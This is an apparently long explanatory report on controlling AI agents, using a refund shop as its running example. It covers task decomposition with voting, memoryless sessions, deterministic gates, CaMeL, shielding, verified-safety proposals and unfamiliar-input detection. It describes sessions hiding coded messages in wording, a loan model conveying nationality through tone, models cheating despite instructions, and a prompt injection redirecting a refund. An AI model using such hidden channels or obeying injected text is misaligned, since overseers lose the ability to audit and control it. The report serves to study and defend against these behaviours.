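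A single agent working through a long task also slips now and then, so division doesn't create this problem. It does make a remedy practical, because several sessions can answer the same small question and the orchestrator can compare their answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a simple voting rule. The orchestrator keeps collecting answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If there are only two candidate answers, and each session independently picks the right one with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

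1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Switching every vote to the other answer gives an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds are 99 × 99 × 99 to 1, or about 970,000 to 1.

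| Lead required (k), at 99% per vote | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed | Chance that 1,000,000 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 90% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 99% |

The average number of votes per step is roughly k/(2p − 1), which is 3.1 for a lead of three and 4.1 for a lead of four. Raising the chance of success over a million steps from 36% to 99% therefore takes only about a third more votes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the job's length, so even a far longer job needs only a few more votes per step.

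The pieces have to be small, though, because the voting counts matching answers, and two long answers rarely match in every detail. In the cost formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive, giving each session m steps instead of one multiplies the expected cost by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance of getting a step right. If p is 99%, sessions of ten steps cost 9% more in total than sessions of one step, and sessions of 1,000 steps cost about 23,000 times as much.

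All of this assumes that each session is right more than half the time, and that different sessions make independent errors on the same step. Independence means that if one session misreads a photograph, the next is no more likely than usual to misread it.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant's AI lab, tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with twenty disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution in one go succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

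In the divided version, each session made one move. It received the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned its move and the resulting position. A program passed that position to the next session. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning before it answers. A move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted.

Before counting the answers, the program also discarded any that were longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or in the wrong format, and sampled again. The researchers had noticed that when the model's reasoning went wrong, its answers tended to be long and badly formatted, so they didn't try to repair answers in the wrong format.

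The system made every move correctly, which fits the formula. About one short answer in 1,000 was wrong, and at that rate a lead of three votes gives about a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle, while a lead of two would give only about 35%.

The run took more than three million model calls. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by the expected cost of the whole job, and estimate that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. A reasoning model with a higher price per move would have cost more overall even if it never made a mistake, because the job would still have taken a million moves.

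The researchers also told the model how to solve the puzzle. Each prompt contained a two-part procedure: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. Repeating this procedure solves the puzzle without any need to understand it, and a few lines of ordinary code can do so almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points. They wanted to test whether models can follow instructions, separately from whether they can work out what to do. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The experiment is good evidence that voting makes a job reliable once it has been divided, but it provides almost no evidence about how to divide a new job.

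In a smaller experiment in the paper's appendix, models did more than follow a supplied procedure. They split each multiplication problem into two simpler ones, split those again, and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and reached the researchers' 95% target for six-digit numbers. However, there is also a well-known way to divide multiplication into smaller problems.

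Meyerson and colleagues argue that extreme decomposition would make AI safer. A session with one small purpose needs little information and few ways to act, so people can isolate and audit it more easily. Collusion between separate sessions would also be harder. And if small models can do most of the work, fewer jobs need a powerful, possibly dangerous model. The experiment didn't test any of these claims, since a session that can only move a disk has no opportunity to do harm. The claim about small models has the most support, because a small model did the whole job, though it followed a plan that people had supplied.

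### When the voters make the same mistake

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. It never got the same step wrong twice, which suggests that its errors were close to independent. But the full run had exceptions, such as move 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other.

The published answers show that some sessions read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. They treated disk 14 as the top disk, although disk 2 was on top, and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of the published wrong answers contain this illegal move but describe the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as different answers. This split the votes for the wrong move and made it easier for the right answer to win.

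*LEAD* (2026) found that voting can fail in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where two sets of counters swap sides by sliding and jumping. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on longer versions OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time. When each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, adding votes makes the right answer less likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2%. A single move like this is enough to make the whole chain fail. The hard moves often differed between models, so combining votes from several models might help, much as the advocates of stateless sessions suggested using models with different training histories.

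Milder correlation also sets a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot reduce. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives this minimum for voters whose judgement is partly shared and partly private. If each voter is right 99% of the time and half the variation in their judgement is shared, the model's equations imply that even an unlimited number of voters would reach the wrong majority about once in 2,000 decisions. A chain of 1,000 such decisions would succeed only about 61% of the time, compared with 99.9% if votes were independent and each decision required a three-vote lead.

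*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) expresses the same problem as an effective number of voters. For three voters whose errors have correlation ρ, this number is 3/(1 + 2ρ), so three voters with a correlation of 0.5 count as one and a half independent ones. Letting the models debate before voting didn't help with this, and the most consistent effect of debate in the paper's experiments was that they agreed more often on wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical theory of how division and cross-checking reduce errors, leaves open debate out of its main model because debaters can be persuasive, confident and wrong.

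Sessions that run on the same model are likely to fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) lists shared training data and a common prompt among the causes. These shared failures are worse for safety than for accuracy. If the session that proposes a refund and the session that checks it run on the same model, a customer's message that fools one will probably fool the other, and any unwanted aim left by training will be in both.

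### Gains and losses on realistic work

The Hanoi experiment required no discussion between sessions. In realistic work, agents usually have to share their findings and agree on what to do next, which takes effort that a single agent would spend on the task.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured the trade-off by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the others, they reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or did both. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. They kept the tools, instructions and total amount of computation the same, so that a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

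| Tasks | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so the +81% for financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

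Financial analysis divides naturally into separate jobs. One agent can read news about regulation while another goes through a company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Across all the tasks, a single agent averaged about 7 turns and a team with an orchestrator about 28.

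Kim and colleagues conclude that division suits parallel tasks and harms sequential ones. But division worked perfectly on the Towers of Hanoi, which is about as sequential as a task can be. The important difference is probably that the puzzle had a fixed rule and a position that could be described in a few lines, so the work was easy to hand over. The puzzle setup also allowed for several votes on every move, whereas the Minecraft teams' conversation used up part of a fixed allowance.

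The loss on planning may also have another cause. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and on the planning tasks a single agent already reached that rate. They call this their most robust finding, and the threshold matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests. The statistical support is weaker, however. Under their strictest checks, single-agent success still predicted success in general, but the separate term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents did not clearly hold up. If the threshold is real, teams of agents will improve results on fewer tasks as models get better at working alone.

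Kim and colleagues report that agents without a common checker amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Measured by the share of tasks that failed, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

Proponents of bounded tasks divide work mainly to control it, so they don't need teams to outperform single agents. With an orchestrator, a team did about 3% worse than a single agent on software repairs, a loss many companies might accept for a system they can inspect. Few would accept the loss on planning, where the same arrangement was half as successful as the single agent.

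According to the theory behind the million-step experiment, a job is best divided into one step per session, but the theory assumes that every step is equally hard and every session gets all it needs. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, tried several piece sizes on a task the refund shop might also face, working out the value-added tax on a transaction. The undivided version produced 49 wrong runs, the coarsest division 56, two medium divisions 34 each, and the finest 46. When the pieces were large, mistakes often began with the choice of which country's tax applied. In the finest division, 39 of the 46 failures began at the last step, where a session with a very narrow view of the job had to reconcile the other sessions' results.

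Cutting a task into steps also lets a mistake in one step spread to later ones. *OrchestraBench* (2026) introduced faults into chains of sessions running on Anthropic's Claude models. The damage from visible tool failures didn't spread, but when a session passed on a plausible wrong result, the error's average reach grew from 0.93 in chains of three steps to 4.67 in chains of seven. A program that checks only the format of each output will catch a crash but let through a well-formatted wrong amount, and every later step will build on it.

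Dividing a task can still work in practice. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a perfect score on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in smartphone apps, using separate components to plan, assign and carry out the work. The system also verified its actions and recovered from errors, so division wasn't the only reason for the result. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that total token use kept rising as teams grew, although use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight.

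### Sessions that forget

Erasing memory between sessions keeps each one focused, but supporters value the erasure more for safety. Gaining money or access usually takes many steps, and a session that ends after one step can't take the next. A session also has no running total to increase, such as a shop's profit for the year, because other sessions will be doing the work by the time the total has grown. Supporters conclude that sessions without memory can't plan together.

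Critics reply that capable work needs memory. A personal assistant isn't very useful if it forgets its user's preferences every evening, and someone designing a building has to remember why they rejected earlier designs. More generally, Kim and colleagues write that a single agent keeps one continuous record of its work, whereas a team loses information because it has to compress what it knows into messages.

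Supporters answer that the system can keep its memory in files outside the model. The assistant could begin each session by reading notes about its user, and a different model could take over the next day. This preserves much of the usefulness, but supporters can then no longer claim that sessions can't take part in a long plan. In the Hanoi experiment, no session remembered anything, yet each one wrote down the position for the next, and together they completed a plan of a million moves. Long plans are still possible when memory is erased, but they have to pass through records that people can read.

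The value of this depends on how much hidden information those records can carry. Each Hanoi move has only one right answer, so a session that changed its move to send a message would be wrong and lose the vote. A refund session that can answer only "pay", "decline" or "refer" can also hide very little. But the owner also wants a written reason, which can be worded in many ways. If a session can choose between two equally good wordings in 20 places, it can send any of about a million messages to a later session that has the code, and the text would look normal to an employee. The loan model in the MONA experiments did something similar when it conveyed nationality through tone.

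One proposed test is to have a different model continue the work from the same record. If it does much worse than the original model would have, the record may contain something that only the original could read. This would catch a hidden code that the work depends on, but not a message unrelated to the work, because the second model could do the job without noticing it. The orchestrator could also have another model paraphrase every text before passing it on, which would destroy many codes based on wording but might also lose a detail that a customer's claim depends on. Agents also sometimes find channels that nobody intended, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in.

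Sessions of the same model may push a user in the same direction without communicating. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to recommend that its users rely on it more. One session advises the shop to automate its replies, another to automate its stock orders, and a third to drop the weekly check by an employee. No session has information about the others, but over a year their combined advice would make the shop rely more on the model. An inspector would find no secret messages, because the shared tendency comes from the model's training. To find it, the shop would have to look at the advice as a whole or compare it with advice from a different model.

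### Who divides the job?

The refund desk and the Hanoi experiment both used an ordinary program as the orchestrator. Such a program is easy to trust because it follows a fixed list of steps and has no goal of its own. But somebody had to work out how to divide the job before the list could be written. For a new kind of job, a person or a model has to work out the division.

Suppose the owner tells a model to "reduce what refunds cost us" and lets it create whatever subtasks it chooses. This orchestrator is itself an open-ended agent that plans the whole job, decides what happens next, and acts through the small sessions. Its goal is large and lasting, so the argument that small tasks give little reason to seek power doesn't apply to it. Erasing the sessions' memories doesn't help much, since the orchestrator has to keep notes to combine their results.

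One reply is Drexler's point that a divided job has a written plan, which people can inspect. In a small example from *OrchestraBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved a set of easy arithmetic problems correctly whether or not it divided them. Dividing them let a reviewer recover and check all of the intermediate results, compared with an average of only 37% when the model answered in one step.

Someone still has to read the plan. The refund shop runs about 1,200 sessions a day from the same four specifications, which the owner can read in a few minutes. If the orchestrator wrote a new specification for every session, reading them at 30 seconds each would take ten hours a day. The owner would soon have another model read them, and that model might miss the same problems as the orchestrator. A written plan can also leave out its purpose. "List the customers who have complained more than twice" could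 be part of a check for fraud or of a scheme to discourage complaints.

Another reply is to make the division a bounded task. One session proposes a way to split the job and then ends, other sessions vote on the proposals, and a program carries out the winning proposal. The multiplication experiment worked roughly like this. No single component pursues the overall goal from start to finish, though the voters still need to know the goal to judge whether a split serves it. Voting is also harder here than in the puzzle, because two good plans seldom match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues list this among their unsolved problems.

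The orchestrator might not have to be a very capable model. On the web research tasks, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the team with the weak orchestrator even scored higher than an all-strong team (42% against 32%), while OpenAI's and Google's models did worse when mixed. These results come from one benchmark. If they hold more widely, the shop could show the whole job to a model that is too weak to do much with it, and save the strong model for sessions that are each given one claim.

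A person can decide once how to divide the refund desk's work into subtasks and leave that division unchanged for years. If the owner wants the system to take on new kinds of work every week, a model will probably have to do the dividing, and the shop will need a way to stop a bad subtask before a session carries it out.

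## How does an outside framework block an action?

When a language model approves a refund, it only produces text. The money moves after ordinary software reads that text and sends a request to the bank. The gate sits between the software and the bank, where it can block the request whether the owner or another model wrote the subtask behind it. People can also check the request there without knowing how the model arrived at it.

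### One refund on its way to the bank

The session that applies the refund rule submits its proposal in a fixed form, with an order number and an amount. The gate first confirms that this kind of session may propose payments at all, which the session that reads photographs may not. It then looks up the order in the shop's records and applies the shop's four limits, numbered here for reference:

1. Refuse a payment larger than the price of the order.
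2. Refuse a second payment on the same order.
3. Refuse a payment that would take the day's total above $5,000.
4. Hold a payment above $200 until an employee approves it.

If the payment passes, the gate records it and sends it to the bank. A refusal goes back to the orchestrator with the number of the rule, and the orchestrator can close the claim or refer it to an employee. Three proposals from one afternoon might go like this:

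| Proposal | Price of the order | Already paid on it | Day's total so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 for a cracked kettle | $60 | $0 | $1,840 | Pay |
| $60 for the same kettle, an hour later | $60 | $60 | $2,310 | Refuse under rule 2 |
| $900 for a damaged wardrobe | $900 | $0 | $2,310 | Hold under rule 4 |

The session that made the second proposal correctly used the information it had. The customer had written twice, the photograph showed a crack, and the delivery was recent. But the session had no record of the first payment, so the gate must keep one. The gate must also record each payment before considering the next, or two sessions that propose the same refund at the same time could both succeed. And it must take the price from the order record, because otherwise a session that misread $60 as $600 would raise its own limit.

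However badly the model behaves, the shop can't pay out more than $5,000 a day in refunds, though those refunds may still be wrong. At that limit, they could still total about $1.8 million a year, so the owner would want other checks as well.

### Why the model can't be its own gate

Writing the four rules into the model's instructions instead would not be enough, although the model would probably follow them most of the time. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on safety and policy for agents, explains why in *Agent Safety is a Box*. He writes that people use agents because agents can make progress when something unexpected happens, where a conventional program would get stuck. The same flexibility makes it hard to guarantee that an agent will respect a limit. Careful prompting and training help an agent succeed more often and at lower cost, but Brooker considers them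 insufficient for safety. METR's tests support him, since one model cheated just as often when told not to.

His remedy is a "box", an exact, deterministic layer of control outside the agent. Deterministic means that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. In his example, the box allows one refund per order, never for more than the purchase price. The box's owner can work out the largest possible refund without keeping up with the latest tricks for misleading a model.

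Each session runs in an isolated environment where network controls let it send data only to a gateway. The gateway determines which tools the agent has and what it may do with each one. In the simplest case, the agent gets some of the permissions of the person it works for, and no others. In the refund shop, no session should ever hold the password to the payment account, because controlling access to the payment service is useless if a session can log in to the bank's website.

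The tools can also have effects that the gate's rules don't cover. If the shop's refund tool emails the customer a free-text note with every payment, an agent allowed to pay refunds can also send emails. Brooker mentions this problem but is fairly relaxed about it, because cloud services are generally designed to restrict clients as if they had bad intentions. A script the shop's owner wrote quickly probably lacks those restrictions.

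Brooker's sample policy for a refund agent permits refunds below $500. It checks the agent's identity, the tool and the amount, but not the item's price or the payment history. On its own, it would allow a $450 refund on a $60 kettle, and another a minute later. The shop could add checks on price and payment history, but the gate would then need access to the order records. Amazon's product also lets customers write a rule in plain English and converts it into the formal policy language. That is convenient for an owner who can't program, but someone still has to check the conversion, because the gate will enforce the rule even if it is wrong.

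### Keeping the customer's words out of the plan

A gate that checks only amounts and payment history can also miss where the details of an action came from. Suppose a customer's message contains an instruction to send the refund to a different account, and the session complies. The amount matches the price and it is the first payment on the order, so the four rules let it through. This is a prompt injection, text inside the data that a model treats as an instruction. A fifth rule, that refunds go only to the card that paid, would stop this attack. But a general assistant that handles email, travel and bank transfers would need similar rules for many details of many tools.

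Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a more general solution called CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material, such as the customer's message, but has no tools and can only return values the program asks for, such as an order number. A malicious message can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where every value came from. Before each action, it checks those origins against a policy, which might require that the account receiving a refund come from the shop's records.

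On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and making bank transfers, CaMeL solved 77% with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some loss is hard to avoid. If the owner asks an assistant to "do what the supplier's email asks", for example, the planning model can't write the program without the email's contents.

CaMeL also can't check whether a value is true. If a customer sends a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle, the second model will report a broken kettle and the program will propose a refund. The order record confirms the price and the card, but nothing in it contradicts the photograph.

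### Simple controllers that overrule clever ones

Long before language models, control engineers faced a version of this problem with controllers that performed well but were too complicated to prove safe. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. A monitor tracks the aircraft or other machine and keeps the complex controller running as long as the simple one could still recover from the current situation. If the next move might put the machine in a situation the simple controller couldn't recover from, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

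In the refund shop, refusing a payment leaves everything as it was. An aircraft keeps moving even when the gate refuses a command, so refusing the last bad command may be too late. The difficult part of Simplex is therefore calculating the set of states from which recovery is possible.

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Before or during training, a program uses a model of the environment to calculate which actions are safe in each state, and the shield blocks or replaces all others. An action counts as safe only if it leaves some way to obey the rules from then on.

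For example, suppose the shop's account must never go below zero. On Thursday it contains $3,100, and on Friday the courier will collect $3,000. A session proposes a $150 refund. The four rules permit it, and it would leave $2,950 in the account. But if no money comes in before Friday, the shop could no longer avoid an overdraft. The program that builds the shield finds such cases by working backwards. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the shop can't avoid a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield then refuses any action that leads to a marked state. On Thursday it would allow up to $100 in refunds.

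The guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is accurate. If the courier collects $3,200, the account goes below zero even though the shield worked correctly. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of quantities being tracked. Ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion states. This is one reason the calculation is better suited to a machine with a few well-understood variables than to an office full of emails.

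### Proving that an action is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee to much more general systems. They don't think testing alone can provide it. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The system's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

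The refund shop's four rules are a very modest specification, and they need almost no world model because they limit payments, not the consequences of payments. If the owner wanted the probability of an overdraft this month to stay below 1%, the verifier would need a model of sales, bills and future claims. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited and beyond. The highest-ranked specification is a complete description of everything people might want in every context.

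The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe in the model for n steps will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per day, that lower bound is about 97% for a month but only 37% for 1,000 days. This favours short runs, and the researchers suggest approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

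The specification may be even harder to get right than the world model. There is no agreed mathematical definition of harm, and substitutes that are easy to measure tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a shop judges its refund desk by the number of complaints, the desk can score well by refunding everyone. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that it can be easier to specify safety for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can define a collision in logic even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Similarly, the shop can define an overdraft even though it can't define "damaged" precisely.

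People are also hard to model. The suggested solution is for the world model to list everything a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and for the verifier to check that the plan is safe in every case. This is a sound way to handle ignorance, but it can block useful actions. If the shop's model allows that every customer might claim a refund tomorrow, the verifier may not approve any refunds today.

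Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, although an explicit assumption can still be wrong. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can inspect.

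An outside framework could require the AI to submit a proof with each proposed action, showing that the action meets a specification, and block the action if the proof fails. Finding a proof can take enormous skill, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. The framework could therefore stay simple and catch a false proof without matching the AI's ability. Its operators would still have to trust the world model and the specification, so most of the remaining risk would be there.

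### The gatekeeper programme changes direction

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to build such a gate that this report describes. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

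The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project on Great Britain's power grid, which will have to coordinate millions of car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. Reinforcement learning could help these devices make local decisions that work together, but grid operators had not adopted it because it lacked safety guarantees. The project was one of nine meant to develop such guarantees for specific applications.

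The programme has since dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team to train AI for the gatekeeper workflow. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million originally meant for this work went to verification tools instead. She also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

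The focus has also shifted to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The agency has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though existing projects will run to completion. ARIA says it made the change because AI progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects only against the AI behind it, so it is less useful if anyone can run a similar model without one.

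For these reasons, which concern timing and politics, the programme is no longer putting most of its effort into demonstrating a gate with a world model. The reasons don't show that such a gate can't work. The programme's possible later applications still include a system much like Simplex, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The new work could still help with simpler gates. A gate is software, and a bug in it could undo its guarantees. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which is a fixed-rule gate for network traffic. Ammann notes that in an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

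### Estimating harm instead of proving safety

Bengio and colleagues propose a guard that blocks an action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The guard does not need a proof, but it depends on the quality of the estimate, which would come from their Scientist AI. This AI is meant to consider many possible explanations of the evidence and weigh them by probability. Doing so in full would take more computing power than anyone has, so a neural network has to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues would therefore also estimate the network's error and apply a stricter threshold when the error could be large. Suppose the guard estimates a 0.6% chance of harm for each of two payments, and the shop's threshold is 1%. If the plausible range is 0.4% to 0.8% for the first and 0.1% to 5% for the second, a cautious guard would allow only the first. It could also spend more time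 reasoning about the second before deciding.

Such a range doesn't cover explanations that the guard has never considered, so a guard that has never come across a new type of fraud might be confident but wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good explanations to exploring a landscape with only an altimeter, where a climber can never be sure of having found every mountain. They propose giving the AI all existing scientific theories to start with, so that it at least doesn't overlook anything people have already thought of, but they concede that this wouldn't guarantee that it finds better ones.

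The threshold is also hard to choose. If 300 payments a day each carry a risk just below 1%, the guard will allow all of them and the shop should expect about three harmful payments a day. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the guard catches every fraud but also stops 2% of honest claims. It will then stop about 20 honest claims for each fraud it catches. This may be acceptable at a refund desk, where an employee can sort out the stopped claims, but operators of a power station or a surgical robot would soon stop using a guard that interrupted it that often.

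Such a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so the shop would need a second very powerful AI to control the first. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scientist AI is meant to have neither goals nor the means to act, and they expect it to become more accurate with more computing power. Whether anyone can build a system that capable without it acquiring goals is an open research question, which they list among their own.

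### When two rules conflict

For all these gates, someone has to decide what counts as acceptable, and reasonable rules can conflict. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture that deals with this openly. They object to designs that mix practical goals and moral constraints inside one model, where nobody can inspect or dispute how the two are balanced.

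In GRACE, a "moral module" uses formal logic to work out which types of action are permitted in the current situation. The agent then chooses the most useful action among them, and a guard checks that the action belongs to a permitted type. The rules are reasons with priorities, so a stronger reason can override a weaker one without deleting it. A moral advisor, who can be a person or a committee, corrects the system case by case and gives a reason for each correction.

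Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist. It starts with two rules: to protect private data, and to follow the patient's expressed wishes, which takes priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it, and the system does nothing. The advisor objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module then adds a rule to report such risks, which overrides the privacy rule.

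Here, blocking the action was the dangerous choice, which shows that a gate can cause harm. The correction also came after the failure, which is acceptable when a shop is learning its refund rules, but it would be irresponsible for a therapist to learn about emergencies by missing them.

Next, the patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. The new rule outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits both reporting the danger and respecting the request, and the agent chooses between them. The agent may well choose sensibly, and Jahn and colleagues count its flexibility as an advantage here. But the hardest moral decision now rests with the component that the architecture was supposed to constrain. If the agent decides to report the danger, the guard can still refuse a call to any number that isn't an emergency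 service.

GRACE is mostly a design so far. Jahn and colleagues cite two small implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with a language model, and are developing a full version. They plan to measure how much the moral constraints reduce the system's usefulness and increase its computing time, and how reliably the system follows them.

### How strict should a gate be?

A gate can enforce only what its rules express, using the information it receives. The owner can make it stricter, but this can add more work than expected. Suppose an employee reviews every claim over $200, which is 4% of the shop's 300 daily claims. At five minutes each, the reviews take an hour a day. If the owner lowers the limit to $50 and 40% of claims exceed it, they take ten hours. The shop then has to hire someone, or the employee starts approving claims without reading them, in which case the stricter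 gate may well be less safe than the old one.

Loose rules have the opposite problem of permitting wrong actions. A $60 refund for a kettle that was never damaged passes all four of the shop's rules. Supporters of gates mostly accept this. Brooker's box is meant to limit what an agent can do, and he still values prompting and training for getting the work done well. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection and expect partial successes to be useful even if the most ambitious version of their plan fails. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. It could still make something else harmful, but it couldn't make those pathogens whatever the AI controlling it tried.

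The framework can be stricter about some actions than others. The refund shop could let small payments through quickly and reserve the slow checks for payments that nobody could reverse. It could also set a higher limit for the kinds of claims the system has handled well, and a lower one for everything else, if it has a reliable way to tell them apart.

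## Can the framework tell when a situation is unfamiliar?

Suppose the owner tested the refund desk on 2,000 old claims before switching it on. The results show roughly how often the desk errs on similar claims, but little about how it handles a claim in a language that none of those customers used. The gate can apply a lower limit to such claims only if it has a detector, a program that identifies unfamiliar inputs before the model's answer takes effect.

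### Scores and thresholds

A distribution specifies how probable each possible input is, and the training distribution is the one that produced a system's training examples. An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a source with a different distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, describe what a deployed system receives as a mixture of the two:

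D = (1 − π)D_in + πD_out

Here D_in is the familiar source, D_out is the unfamiliar one, and π is the share of inputs from D_out. The designers have examples only from D_in and do not know π, but their detector must still recognise inputs from D_out.

Strictly speaking, this definition concerns where an input comes from, not how it looks. An honest customer and a new kind of fraudster could send identical photographs of a cracked kettle, and no detector that examines only the photograph could tell the senders apart.

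Researchers also distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when customers start sending photos from phones with better cameras. A semantic shift brings cases that none of the existing answers fits. If the shop starts selling gift cards, the rule about goods that arrive damaged doesn't cover a card with the wrong balance. The owner wants the refund desk to keep working when the cameras change but stop when a gift card comes up, so a detector that reacts equally to both isn't much use.

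A typical detector scores each input for strangeness. The score might be the distance to the most similar claim in the test set, or it might be based on the model's confidence in its answer. Designers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Any input that scores above the threshold goes to the fallback, which at the refund desk is an employee.

Advocates of stateless sessions argue that this check makes the system as a whole narrow, with a measured failure rate, because the general model may act only on inputs like those in its tests. They are partly right, since the check limits which inputs lead to action. But the model keeps its other abilities, and a hidden instruction in an ordinary-looking complaint could still trigger them. The measured failure rate also applies in use only if the detector works.

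### Mostly false alarms

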